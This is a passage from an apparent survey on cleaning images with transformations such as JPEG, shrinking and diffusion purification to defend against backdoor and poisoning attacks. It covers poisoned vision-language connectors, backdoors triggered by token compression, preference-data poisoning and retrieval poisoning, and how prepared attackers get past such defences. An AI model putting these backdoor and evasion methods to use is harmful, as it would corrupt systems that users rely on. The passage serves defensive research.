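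The strength of the defence depends on how many pixels the image is shrunk by. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, shrinking by 2 pixels cut the success rate of BadNets to 22.7% and 14.9%, and shrinking by 4 pixels cut it to 1.6% and 1.5%. An image shrunk by 4 pixels has 77% as many pixels, so it loses fine detail, and the object is smaller than the network expects. Li and colleagues gave the clean accuracy only for 4 pixels, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by shrinking by 4 pixels instead of 2. Shrinking has no effect on a trigger that doesn't depend on position, such as a rotation of the whole image.

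Adding noise means adding a random number to every pixel, with the standard deviation setting the strength. The noise masks a faint, precisely computed perturbation, along with any equally faint real texture, but does much less to a large trigger. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports a test on vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, using an object in the scene as the trigger. JPEG at a quality of 20 and strong added noise each did little harm to ordinary performance, with the robots still completing between 91% and 95% of their tasks. They also gave little protection, as the attack still worked at least 87% of the time.

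### Autoencoders and diffusion models

An autoencoder uses one network to compress an image into a short code and another to rebuild the image from it. A perturbation that doesn't fit into the code disappears, and so does unusual real detail. A shorter code makes the transformation stronger. In Li and colleagues' tests, an autoencoder cut the success rate of BadNets to 2.1% on one network, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. Both results were slightly worse than ShrinkPad's.

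A masked autoencoder hides some patches of an image and fills them in from the rest, having been trained to match the hidden originals. If it happens to hide a small patch added by an attacker, it can remove that patch completely, but the filled-in area is a guess, which may be wrong for a face or a licence plate. The share of the image that it hides sets the strength. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a defence called BDMAE, which compares the image with its restorations, looks for regions where the appearance or the predicted label changes, and replaces mainly those regions.

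Diffusion purification buries the perturbation in noise and then removes the noise. A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. The standard method, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It begins by mixing the image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the timestep t increases, so a later timestep means less image and more noise. The model then works backwards from the chosen timestep. At each step it estimates the noise in the current image, written ε̂, and removes a little of it:

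xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂] / √αₜ + σₜz

Here αₜ is the noise schedule's value at step t, ᾱₜ is the product of these values up to step t, and σₜz is a small amount of fresh noise. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) sets out both steps.

Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.81 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8 steps out of 255 is 0.063 on this scale, and the mixing reduces it to 0.056. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.44, almost eight times as large. The model can't recover the perturbation or real detail of that size, so it generates plausible detail instead.

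The timestep at which the noising stops sets the strength. Purifiers usually need between 7.5% and 15% of the full number of steps, according to *LightPure* (2024). Too much noise makes the image lose its overall meaning, and the classifier makes more mistakes (*NADD*, 2026). A higher setting also takes longer because computation grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps (*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, 2024). If the full process has 1,000 steps, the usual range means running a large network 75 to 150 times for every image.

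Chen and Lu measured how much purifiers change ImageNet photographs. DiffPure changed a typical pixel by about 14 steps out of 255, while their own purifier, a masked autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into the originals, changed it by about 5. They also argue that diffusion models pull unusual images towards their training data. Classifiers usually learn to cope with altered colours during training, but diffusion models usually aren't trained on such images. A purifier can therefore do more harm on oddly coloured photographs than its results on a standard test set suggest. Their comparison covers only attackers who didn't tailor their images to the purifier.

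### Early tests on ImageNet

In 2017, Xu and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction and two kinds of smoothing as ways to clean inputs with little computation. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated odd pixels. Non-local means averages small patches that look alike, even if they are far apart. The table shows their results on ImageNet, averaged over nine attacks.

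| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| 5 bits per channel | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| 4 bits per channel | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Non-local means | 65.4% | 57.1% |

(Accuracy on attacked images can exceed clean accuracy because every attack started from photographs that the network had classified correctly.)

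The attackers did not know about the transformations, and Xu and colleagues advised against relying on any of them alone. They instead proposed a detector that compares the network's predictions before and after the transformation. On ImageNet, it caught 85% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of about 5%.

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested three more elaborate methods on a network with a clean accuracy of about 76%. The first averaged the network's predictions over 30 random crops of each image. The second, total variation minimisation, kept a random half of the pixels and rebuilt the rest as smoothly as possible. The third, quilting, reassembled the image from a library of a million small patches taken from clean photographs. The network classified 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly with cropping, and 30% to 40%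 with either of the other two methods.

Quilting badly hurt clean accuracy until the network was retrained on quilted images, which brought it to 69.7%, compared with 66.3% for total variation minimisation and 65.4% for cropping. Under a strong iterative attack on the retrained networks, the order reversed. Cropping kept 43.9% accuracy, total variation minimisation 41.0% and quilting 33.2%. JPEG compression at quality 75 and reduction to 3 bits were weak in the same test. The attacker did not know which transformation the defender would apply, and an attacker who optimises the image through the transformation is a harder test.

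### REFINE and the cost of stronger settings

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off between blocking attacks and preserving clean accuracy. In its scenario, the defender has a trained classifier that may contain a backdoor, cannot change its weights, and has some unlabelled clean images. The study tested ShrinkPad and BDMAE against BadNets on CIFAR-10, strengthening ShrinkPad by widening its padding and BDMAE by hiding a larger share of the image. As either defence was strengthened, both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy fell.

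Chen and colleagues then compared the defences against seven backdoor attacks, testing each defence at one setting. The BadNets, label-consistent and physical attacks use a small visible patch, and the physical attack also trains the network to recognise the patch after it has been moved and resized. Adaptive-Patch is designed to make the network's internal responses to poisoned images resemble its responses to clean ones. The blended attack mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and BATT rotates it by a particular angle. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent.

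| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2 / 100 | 84.5 / 13.4 | 89.5 / 3.2 | 90.4 / 0.8 |
| Label-consistent | 92.1 / 96.0 | 85.9 / 9.6 | 90.2 / 4.6 | 91.0 / 0.8 |
| Physical | 93.8 / 100 | 90.1 / 13.7 | 93.1 / 3.8 | 90.8 / 1.7 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 91.3 / 97.2 | 84.4 / 9.3 | 89.1 / 10.3 | 90.3 / 0.8 |
| Blended | 91.0 / 100 | 84.0 / 5.9 | 89.1 / 84.8 | 89.9 / 1.7 |
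| WaNet | 91.2 / 100 | 84.5 / 34.8 | 87.5 / 99.9 | 90.3 / 1.0 |
| BATT | 92.5 / 100 | 86.1 / 100 | 91.7 / 100 | 90.5 / 1.2 |

One explanation for the trade-off is that a defender who cannot tell which features of the image belong to the trigger has to alter all of them, including those the classifier needs. A plot of the network's internal features supports this, showing that stronger settings moved the features of clean images as well as those of triggered ones.

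They also offer a theorem. Let F(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives for an image x, and let x̃ be the transformed image. For a network with K classes, the theorem is

average of ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the network's features for the original images and for the transformed ones. If each set of features is a cloud of points, W is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to form the other. The factor α measures how strongly a transformed image depends on its original. Chen and colleagues apply the inequality to triggered images. If the transformation barely moves their features, the output barely changes, so the network still gives the attacker's label.

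The theorem sets an upper bound on how much the output changes. This limits what a gentle transformation can achieve, but it doesn't prove that a strong one must reduce clean accuracy. A transformation could move the features of triggered images a long way and leave those of clean images where they were, as a perfect trigger remover would. The probabilities can also change a good deal while the correct class remains the most probable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees nothing about clean images, and their own results include an exception to the trade-off. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, ShrinkPad raised the clean accuracy of the network with the BATT backdoor from 67.8% to 70.4%.

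The inequality also fails as written. Suppose a transformation replaces each image with another drawn at random from the same collection. The overall distribution of features doesn't change, so W is zero and the theorem implies that no output changes. But when an image of a truck replaces one of a cat, the output does change. The proof wrongly treats the classes whose probabilities change most as if they were the same for every pair of images. It is true, however, that the probabilities for an image cannot move further than the features from which the network calculates them, because that last calculation never increases distances. This simpler statement is enough for the argument about gentle transformations.

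### Remapping the outputs

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to reassign the network's output labels at random so that no class keeps its own. In one of their examples, the output "airplane" means "cat". The defender then trains an autoencoder to transform each image so that the unchanged network's output is correct under the new labels. A photograph of a cat, for example, must be transformed into an image that the network classifies as an airplane. Training treats the backdoored network's predictions on the clean images as the correct classes. An extra term in the training objective draws transformed images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

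People cannot interpret the redrawn images. Because the images do not have to resemble the originals, the autoencoder can destroy the trigger. REFINE kept the attack success rate below 3% in all 14 tests, seven on CIFAR-10 and seven on the ImageNet subset. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by between 0.8 and 3.0 percentage points. On the ImageNet subset, it improved for only three of the seven attacks in Chen and colleagues' table, although they write that it improved. With the physical attack, it fell from 71.6% to 67.1%.

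Training the same autoencoder without the remapping slightly raised clean accuracy against BadNets, from 90.9% to 91.2%, but it also raised the attack success rate from 0.7% to 70.8%. For WaNet, the success rate rose from 0.9% to 99.5%, and only the physical attack stayed below 2%. The attacks probably succeed more often because, without the remapping, the autoencoder can get the right answers by copying the image almost unchanged, including the trigger, whereas with the remapping a copied image always gets the wrong answer.

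The remapping may also make the attack success rate misleadingly low. If the trigger survives and the network still outputs the attacker's chosen class, the translation table converts that class to a different one, so the attack counts as a failure even though the image is misclassified. Measuring accuracy on triggered images as well would reveal these errors. For BadNets, Chen and colleagues show that the features of triggered and clean images from one class overlap after the redrawing, which suggests that the trigger is gone in that case. A low success rate can hide misclassification under other defences too. In *Lite-BD* (2026), ShrinkPad cut the success rate of the sinusoidal-signal attack to 0.1%, but only 36.1% of the triggered images were classified correctly.

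REFINE needs little compute but plenty of clean data. Training and testing took 37 minutes on one graphics card, and processing 10,000 images took 6.3 seconds. With only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.0%. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who had trained the backdoored network against a simulated version of the defence. The attack success rate stayed at about 1%, though they note that they have no theoretical guarantee against a better attack.

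The method also depends on one particular classifier with a fixed list of classes. Other models couldn't use the redrawn images stored in a training set or retrieval database, and a vision-language model that answers in free text has no short list of answers to translate.

### Unknown images and unknown pixels

A defender who can't find the trigger within an image alters the whole image, just as one who can't find the poisoned images in a collection alters all of them, even if only a hundred in a million are poisoned. For example, ShrinkPad alters an entire CIFAR-10 image to get rid of the BadNets trigger, which covers 9 of its 1,024 pixels, or less than 1%.

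BDMAE acts like a selective transformation because it looks for the suspicious region and mostly leaves the rest alone, so it is an awkward example of a defence that must alter everything. On CIFAR-10, it worked well when there was a patch to find, cutting the success rate of BadNets to 3.2% while lowering clean accuracy by 1.7 points. But 84.8% of blended attacks still worked. ShrinkPad cut that rate to 5.9%, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.1 points. BDMAE's effect on clean accuracy isn't always small, since on the ImageNet subset it lowered clean accuracy under BadNets from 65.4% to 53.6%.

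Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger's pattern from the network and train a purifier to remove it. The best method of this kind that Chen and colleagues tested cut the success rate of BadNets to 5.6%, but the blended attack still succeeded 61.5% of the time because the reconstructed pattern looked little like the real one.

The comparison is weaker for blended or warped triggers, which can alter every pixel of an image and so leave no clean pixels that could go unprocessed. Knowing the trigger's location would not help the defender much, but knowing which images are manipulated still would, because most images in a collection are usually clean and the defender could apply a much harsher setting to only the manipulated ones. The right strength therefore depends on the detector. A setting that is too destructive for a million images may be fine for the 10,000 that a detector has flagged.

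### Finding the right setting

Published figures are a poor guide to how much a transformation will degrade performance on another system. The table shows the results of four tests of ShrinkPad against BadNets on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.5% |
| Li and colleagues, VGG-19 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 1.6% |
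| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 91.2% | 84.5% | 13.4% |
| *Lite-BD* | 95.0% | 69.9% | 49.5% |

The clean cost ranges from 2.7 to 25.1 points for what is nominally the same defence. The networks differ, and the settings may differ too. It may also matter that the people who invented ShrinkPad got the best results, while the others were comparing it with their own methods. A defender should measure the trade-off on the system in question:

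1. Gather clean images from the real source, with their usual compression and colours. Make manipulated copies using several different attacks, including a patch, a faint pattern across the whole image, a warp and a rotation.
2. Run each transformation at a range of strengths, from barely noticeable to clearly damaging. If it involves randomness, repeat each run.
3. At each strength, record the clean cost, the attack success rate and the accuracy on manipulated images.
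4. Plot the clean cost against the attack success rate, with one curve for each transformation and attack. Drop any setting that costs more than another and also protects less.
5. Decide how much clean accuracy the system can afford to lose, and compare the transformations at that cost.
6. Check the chosen setting on images that played no part in choosing it.

Zhang and Gao followed a version of step 5 when they designed their JPEG steps. They searched for the combination that rescued the largest number of attacked images while lowering clean accuracy by less than 1%.

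The ImageNet results from Xu and colleagues show why transformations should be compared at equal clean accuracy. The 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means both left clean accuracy at 65.4%, so the comparison is fair, and accuracy on attacked images was 11 points higher with the median filter. The 3 × 3 median filter lowered clean accuracy by another 3.3 points and gave no extra protection on average, so step 4 would remove it. The 2 × 2 median filter protects more than 4-bit colour but also lowers clean accuracy more, so these results do not show that it is simply better.

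The choice between those two depends on the harm h of an untreated attack and the prevalence p of manipulated images. A stronger setting is better when the extra harm it prevents exceeds the harm from the extra errors it causes on clean images, or when p × h × (fall in r) is greater than (1 − p) × (rise in c). Moving from 4-bit colour to the median filter raises c by 0.026 misread images per clean image and lowers the residual share r from about 0.49 to 0.33. If one image in 10,000 is manipulated, the median filter is better only if an untreated attack does more damage than about 1,600 misread images.

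The defender can evaluate each strength with only a test run when transforming live inputs. Evaluating a strength for a training set also requires planting some poison, transforming the data and training a new model, so trying the full range may be practical only on a smaller model or a sample of the data.

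## Testing the transformation against attackers who prepare for it

An attacker who knows that every image will go through JPEG compression at quality 75 can run the same compression beforehand. With a copy of the model, or of a similar one, the attacker can test images against both the compression and the model, and send only those that still work. The camouflage attack on image resizing already relies on this kind of preparation, since the attacker has to know how the victim's software shrinks a picture. Attackers can therefore prepare for a fixed, public transformation, but most of the results in the previous section were measured against attackers who had not.

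In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator acts as an attacker who knows the defence and measures how often the attack still succeeds. The residual share r can be close to 0 in an ordinary test but close to 1 in an adaptive one.

### Searching through a transformation

Most attacks that perturb images search for a perturbation that works. The attacker's software calculates a gradient, which lists how a small change to each pixel would move the model's output towards the attacker's goal. It changes the pixels slightly in the helpful direction, keeps the total change within a set limit, and repeats.

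Rounding interferes with this search. The JPEG coefficient of 13 in the previous section becomes 10 after rounding, as would 13.1 or 14. Because a small change has no effect, the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. An evaluator who stops there will report a strong defence, even though images that still fool the model after rounding may exist.

Evaluators usually address this by substituting a usable gradient. They run the model with the real rounding, but calculate the gradient as if rounding were a smooth function, such as one that leaves the number unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact but accurate enough for the search to make progress. The search can then favour changes that push a coefficient past a rounding boundary over changes that rounding erases.

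A random transformation causes a different problem, because a gradient calculated for one random draw may not suit the next. The evaluator can average over several draws:

average gradient = (1/m) × [∇L(f(t₁(x))) + … + ∇L(f(tₘ(x)))]

Here x is the image, t₁ to tₘ are m random versions of the transformation, f is the model, and L measures how far the output is from the attacker's goal. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

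An evaluator can also check that the search works by removing the limit on the size of the change. An attacker could then submit a different picture, so if the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the search.

### Why randomness adds little

Random transformations were an early attempt to stop attackers from preparing. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2018 Athalye and colleagues used averaging to break two such defences: the input transformations of Guo, Rana and colleagues, described in the previous section, and a method that randomly rescales the image. Both attacks succeeded 100% of the time. The paper adds that other researchers then proposed defences with more randomness, often after testing them against weak attacks.

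Gao and colleagues found that most of these defences were not random enough to require averaging over several random draws at each step. They repeated the published attacks with one draw per step and adjusted the step size and the number of steps. Each step uses a new draw, so a long attack averages over the draws anyway. Against the transformations of Guo, Rana and colleagues, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,000 gradient calculations instead of 30,000. Against random rescaling, 200 calculations were enough for 100% success.

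They did the same with a defence that rotates each ImageNet photograph by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. The attack caused a misclassification every time with 50 gradient calculations, whether the evaluator divided them into ten steps with five draws each or 50 steps with one draw each.

More randomness makes the attack harder. One defence combined 25 transformations, each with random settings, and researchers took three years to break it. But heavy randomness also lowers the classifier's accuracy, so the defender has to retrain it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection. If no version of the transformation changes the classifier's label for any image, then the transformation can't change its label for an attacked image either.

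They prove a version of this for a simple problem in which each input is a single number. One class centres on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number that averages 1, which shifts both classes upwards. To recover the lost accuracy, the defender moves the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1 and then takes a majority vote over many random draws. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

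| Stage | Correct without an attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Boundary moved | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. This share rises when the defender adds noise and falls back as the defender recovers accuracy. In this example, the share of all inputs that stay correct under attack is never higher with the defence than without it.

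A problem with one number per input is weak evidence about photographs, but Gao and colleagues also saw robustness drop on real image datasets when they retrained classifiers on transformed images. The argument applies less directly to a purifier that restores images well enough for the original classifier to work without retraining. Adaptive tests of diffusion purifiers on web pages come up later.

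### JPEG against a backdoored connector

A recent test on a vision-language model shows how much an attacker's preparation can matter. Developers often build such a model from an image encoder, a language model and a connector, a small network that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a poisoned connector for others to download.

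The attacker trains the connector on one chosen image and 49 altered copies, mixed with 450 clean samples, so that the model responds to the chosen image with "This is a backdoor". Later, the attacker perturbs an ordinary photograph until the connector's output for the photograph resembles its output for the poisoned images. This perturbation acts as the trigger. Without any transformation, the attack works about 99% of the time.

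Wang and colleagues transformed the incoming images in three ways and tested this defence against an attacker who ignored the transformation and one who included it in the search. They measured performance on clean images with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in the model's captions with those in reference captions.

| Transformation | Fall in caption score, from 0.185 | Attack success, unprepared | Attack success, prepared |
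|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.006 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.003 | 0.0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.005 | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Blur, slight | 0.006 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Blur, medium | 0.011 | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Blur, strong | 0.014 | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| 6 bits per channel | 0.007 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 bits per channel | 0.005 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 bits per channel | 0.004 | 0.0% | 99.0% |

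JPEG compression stops every attack by an unprepared attacker and lowers the caption score by at most about 3%. When the attacker prepares for the compression, r is about 0.94 at quality 75 and 0.83 at quality 30.

Reducing the colour depth to 6 bits fails even against the unprepared attacker. At that depth the levels are about 4 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255, so rounding moves a pixel by at most about 2, while the attacker could change each pixel by up to 32. At 4 bits the rounding errors are large enough to spoil a perturbation that doesn't allow for them.

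Wang and colleagues conclude that simple pre-processing is a poor trade-off because it lowers clean performance and a prepared attacker can largely bypass it. Their evidence for the bypass is much stronger than their evidence that JPEG lowers clean performance. The caption score fell slightly more at quality 75 than at quality 30, and more at 6 bits than at 4, which suggests that some of these small differences are noise. Since quality 30 gave more protection than quality 75 with no clear further loss of clean performance, a lower quality might have done better still, but they did not test one.

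The attacker in this test had unusual advantages. The limit of 32 steps was four times the one Gao and colleagues used for random rotation. The attacker had also made the connector and had copies of the encoder and the language model, so they could rehearse the attack almost exactly. An attacker who can only plant images in someone else's training set has much less to rehearse with.

### Attacks that need no preparation

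Some manipulations survive because they use the kind of content that the transformation is meant to preserve. In the robot-control attack from *Inject Once Survive Later*, the trigger is an object in the scene, such as a blue mug. When the mug is on the table, the robot fails at its task. A transformation strong enough to hide the mug would probably also hide the objects the robot has to pick up.

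The weak results for JPEG and noise in the previous section came from an attacker who had not prepared for either. At JPEG quality 20, r is about 0.92, and clean performance falls by 4.2 percentage points. Even this weak result may overstate JPEG's protection, because the study's formula for attack success gives a lower figure when the robot does worse without the trigger.

The mislabelled retrieval entries described earlier also need no preparation. Faint perturbations don't always disappear, though they ought to be easier to remove. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poisoned the data for preference training, in which a vision-language model learns from pairs of better and worse answers about an image. Their attacker perturbs only the images and leaves the questions, answers and preferences correct. One version of the attack aims to make the trained model describe red traffic lights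 as green. It succeeded on 98% of clean test images with a small Qwen model, after the attacker added about 250 pairs to a set of 12,283.

JPEG gave mixed results against this attack. With a moderate amount of compressed poison, the attacker could still get the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The traffic-light attack still worked but needed more poison. An attack meant to make the model call red cars blue had limited success, even with larger amounts. Jian and Yang compressed only the poisoned images, which a defender could do only by knowing which images were poisoned, so the experiment did not measure how much compressing the clean images would harm the model.

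Detecting the poisoned images instead would have been difficult. Three outlier filters ranked the images for two of the tasks. Removing the 10% of images that the best filter ranked as most suspicious would have caught 12.9% of the poisoned ones, compared with 10% for random removal.

### Poison made for compressed datasets

People usually compress image datasets to store and send them, so poisoned images often go through the same transformation as clean ones before any defender acts. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) found that compression disables some faint triggers that rely on fine detail. On CIFAR-10, after compression by a neural network, the FTrojan attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time against one type of network, while the image-warping attack WaNet still succeeded 77.6% of the time. Against a different type of network, WaNet succeeded only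 16.7% of the time.

They then designed an attack that exploits the compressor. Many compressors let the sender preserve more detail in some regions of an image than in others. The attacker compresses the poisoned images with a regular pattern of sharper and slightly less sharp regions, and the classifier learns the pattern as a trigger. The files open normally, and people have trouble seeing the difference. In the main tests, this attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

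A defender could compress the images again with JPEG. On road signs, the attack with a coarse pattern still succeeded 97% of the time after compression at quality 90 and 80% of the time at quality 50. With a finer pattern, the rates were 97% and 73%. The coarse pattern survives heavy compression better, but it is also easier to detect. A simple detector trained on examples of each pattern had a balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f, of 87% for the coarse pattern and 71% for the fine one. Compression can therefore push an attacker towards triggers that are easier to detect, so it is useful alongside a detector even when it doesn't stop the attack alone. However, the detector needed examples of the pattern it was tested on. When it was trained on the fine pattern and tested on the coarse one, its balanced accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

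### When compression activates a backdoor

Token compression can make an attack work that would otherwise fail. It happens inside a vision-language model, whereas image compression changes the pixels or the file. The model turns an image into a long series of numerical units, called visual tokens, before its language model processes them. To save computing time, many systems discard most of these tokens and keep the ones that seem most important.

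Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a backdoor to activate only when tokens are compressed. In a captioning test, triggered images produced the attacker's text 0.26% of the time with all tokens present, and between 92.6% and 99.8% of the time under seven token-compression methods that the attacker had not used in training.

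The method relies on the trigger taking up a larger share of the tokens after compression. Suppose an image produces 500 tokens and the trigger affects 25 of them, or 5%. If the compressor keeps 64 tokens and 20 of them come from the trigger, the trigger's share rises to 31%. The attacker trains the model to answer normally when it receives all the tokens and to output the attacker's text when it receives the reduced set.

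The transformation creates the harm in this attack, so r is far above 1. When Zhang and colleagues tested six detectors against it, AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.67 with all tokens present and from 0.60 to 0.89 with token compression switched on. They recommend inspecting models under the same compression that the deployed system will use.

That experiment doesn't show that JPEG would activate their backdoor, but Li, Chen and Chen describe older attacks that use image compression traces as the trigger. These attacks depend on clean images being uncompressed, and on CIFAR-10 they succeeded only 23% and 27% of the time when every image went through the same compressor. But if someone downloads a model with such a backdoor and then starts compressing live inputs, every image might carry the trigger. Testing clean accuracy with the compression switched on would probably reveal this at once.

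### Attackers who do not know the defence

For the connector attack, preparation by the attacker raises the amount of damage an attack must do before JPEG compression at quality 75 is worthwhile. The threshold is given by the break-even formula K = (1 − p)/[p(1 − r)]. If one image in 10,000 is manipulated, compression is better than doing nothing against the unprepared attacker when an untreated attack does more than about 10,000 times as much damage as the compression does to a clean image. Against the prepared attacker, the threshold is about 167,000 times at quality 75, with r at 0.94, and about 59,000 times at quality 30.

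If r is near 1, even a small loss of accuracy on clean images is therefore not worth accepting, because the defender gets almost no protection in return. The transformation also takes computing time, and a defender who trusts the result of an ordinary test may drop other safeguards. The per-image figures can also understate the risk. If an attacker can submit two images and the attempts are independent, a success rate of 82.5% per image gives about a 97% chance that at least one succeeds.

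An evaluation in which the attacker knows everything describes the worst case, and many real attackers know less. None of these studies measures how often attackers know the defence. If half of the attacks on the connector came from prepared attackers, r for JPEG at quality 75 would be about 0.47 and the break-even figure would be about 19,000, roughly twice the figure for unprepared attackers alone and far below the worst case.

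Preparing for the wrong transformation may not help the attacker. Li, Chen and Chen adapted FTrojan to the neural compressor by preserving the fine detail that its trigger needs, which raised its success rate on road signs from 31% to 89%. When the images also went through JPEG, the adapted attack succeeded 11% to 26% of the time. A transformation that would fail if the attacker knew about it may therefore still give some protection if the defender keeps the choice private.

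How long this lasts depends on the setting. A public service that answers unlimited queries gives attackers many chances to work out how it transforms their images, and every attacker will expect a transformation that becomes standard practice. Someone cleaning a training set once, in private, reveals much less. For that defender, r probably lies between the unprepared and the prepared figure, so it makes sense to check whether the transformation is worth using at both.

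## Cleaning a whole training set or retrieval database

A defender who cleans a stored collection transforms each image only once. But every model that later trains on the collection and every system that retrieves from it must use the altered images.

### Purifying a retrieval database

Liu and colleagues tested this on a retrieval database that they had poisoned themselves. A retriever converts the user's question (a photograph and a sentence) and every stored image-text pair into lists of numbers, then fetches the three pairs whose numbers are closest to the question's. The attack works only if a planted pair is among those three and leads the model to the attacker's answer.

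The text does the second job. The attacker has a language model write a false description and revise it until that model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the description. The attacker also copies the expected question into the text, which makes the pair look more relevant. The two versions of the attack use different images:

- In the mislabelled ("dirty-label") version, the attacker reuses the photograph from the expected question, such as a real picture of the White House with a text about Buckingham Palace.
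- In the perturbed ("clean-label") version, an image generator draws a picture that fits the false text. The attacker then changes each pixel by up to 32 steps out of 255 until the retriever rates the pair as close to the question. This requires a copy of the retriever.

Liu and colleagues purified all 335,135 images in OVEN, a database that links photographs to Wikipedia entries, along with the planted images. Their purifier removes fine detail with a simple linear transformation, then a diffusion model restores the picture. They tested 50 questions, with five planted pairs for each.

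| | Before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with no attack | 82% | 70% |
| Attack success, perturbed images | 88% | 22% |
| Attack success, mislabelled images | 96% | 92% |

The 22% success rate is probably as low as any purifier could get. When Liu and colleagues planted the generated pictures without perturbing them, the attack also succeeded 22% of the time. So the purifier seems to have removed the perturbation's entire effect, and the remaining successes come from pairs that the retriever scores as relevant anyway.

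Purification made the planted photograph in the mislabelled pairs slightly different from the user's. Planted pairs fell from 100% to about 73% of the three retrieved results, but one or two false texts were usually enough to mislead the model.

Removing duplicate images is much simpler and worked better against the mislabelled pairs. Liu and colleagues found the duplicates by comparing the cryptographic hashes of all the images. The five mislabelled pairs for each question shared one photograph, so only one pair remained. The attack success rate fell from 96% to 78% on OVEN, and from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek, the larger database. Hashing takes very little time and doesn't alter any picture. However, it had no effect on the perturbed images, whose files all differ, and an attacker could evade it by changing one pixel in each copy. It might also remove genuine pairs that share a picture, and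 Liu and colleagues did not measure accuracy after duplicate removal without an attack.

Changing how the system searches hurt ordinary performance far more than purification did. On 20 InfoSeek questions with no attack, searching by image alone cut the share of correct answers from 95% to 35%, and searching by text alone cut it to 15%. Running both searches and merging the results lowered it to 60%.

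### How many questions must be under attack

The earlier condition for blanket transformation to beat doing nothing needs one change here. It has to count questions instead of images, because five planted pairs can spoil a question however large the database is. Let q be the share of incoming questions that an attacker has targeted. Purification loses 0.12 correct answers for each untargeted question and prevents 0.66 forced answers for each targeted one. If a forced answer does h times as much damage as a lost answer, purification is worthwhile when

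q × 0.66h > (1 − q) × 0.12.

For mislabelled images, 0.04 replaces 0.66. The break-even values of q are:

| Damage from one forced answer | Perturbed images | Mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Same as one lost answer | 15% | 75% |
| 100 times one lost answer | 0.18% | 2.9% |

Attackers are unlikely to have targeted 15% of the questions in an ordinary service. A rate of 0.18%, or about one question in 550, is more plausible, especially if the attacker chooses popular questions. Purification might therefore make sense for a medical system, where a forced answer could lead to the wrong treatment, but not for an app that identifies landmarks.

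These figures are rough. The fall from 82% to 70% is only six questions out of 50, so the real loss could easily be half as large or well above 12 points. Stopping an attack also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On questions targeted with perturbed images, accuracy rose from 8% to about 62%, a gain of 54 points. If a forced answer is no worse than any other wrong answer, the break-even share is closer to 18% than 15%. The calculation also leaves out computing time and attackers who design their images to get past the purifier.

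### The computing cost at larger scale

The OVEN job took about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 92 GPU-hours, which is about one GPU-second per image. At that rate, a billion images would take about 275,000 GPU-hours. That would be eleven or twelve days on a thousand A100s, and would cost about $550,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. These estimates are extrapolated from one job and would change with the hardware, image size and purifier.

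An organisation that trains large models could run this once, but a small research group probably could not. Adding an image to a purified database takes only one more GPU-second. For databases the size of OVEN, the lost answers are a bigger objection than the computing time.

### Purifiers for training sets

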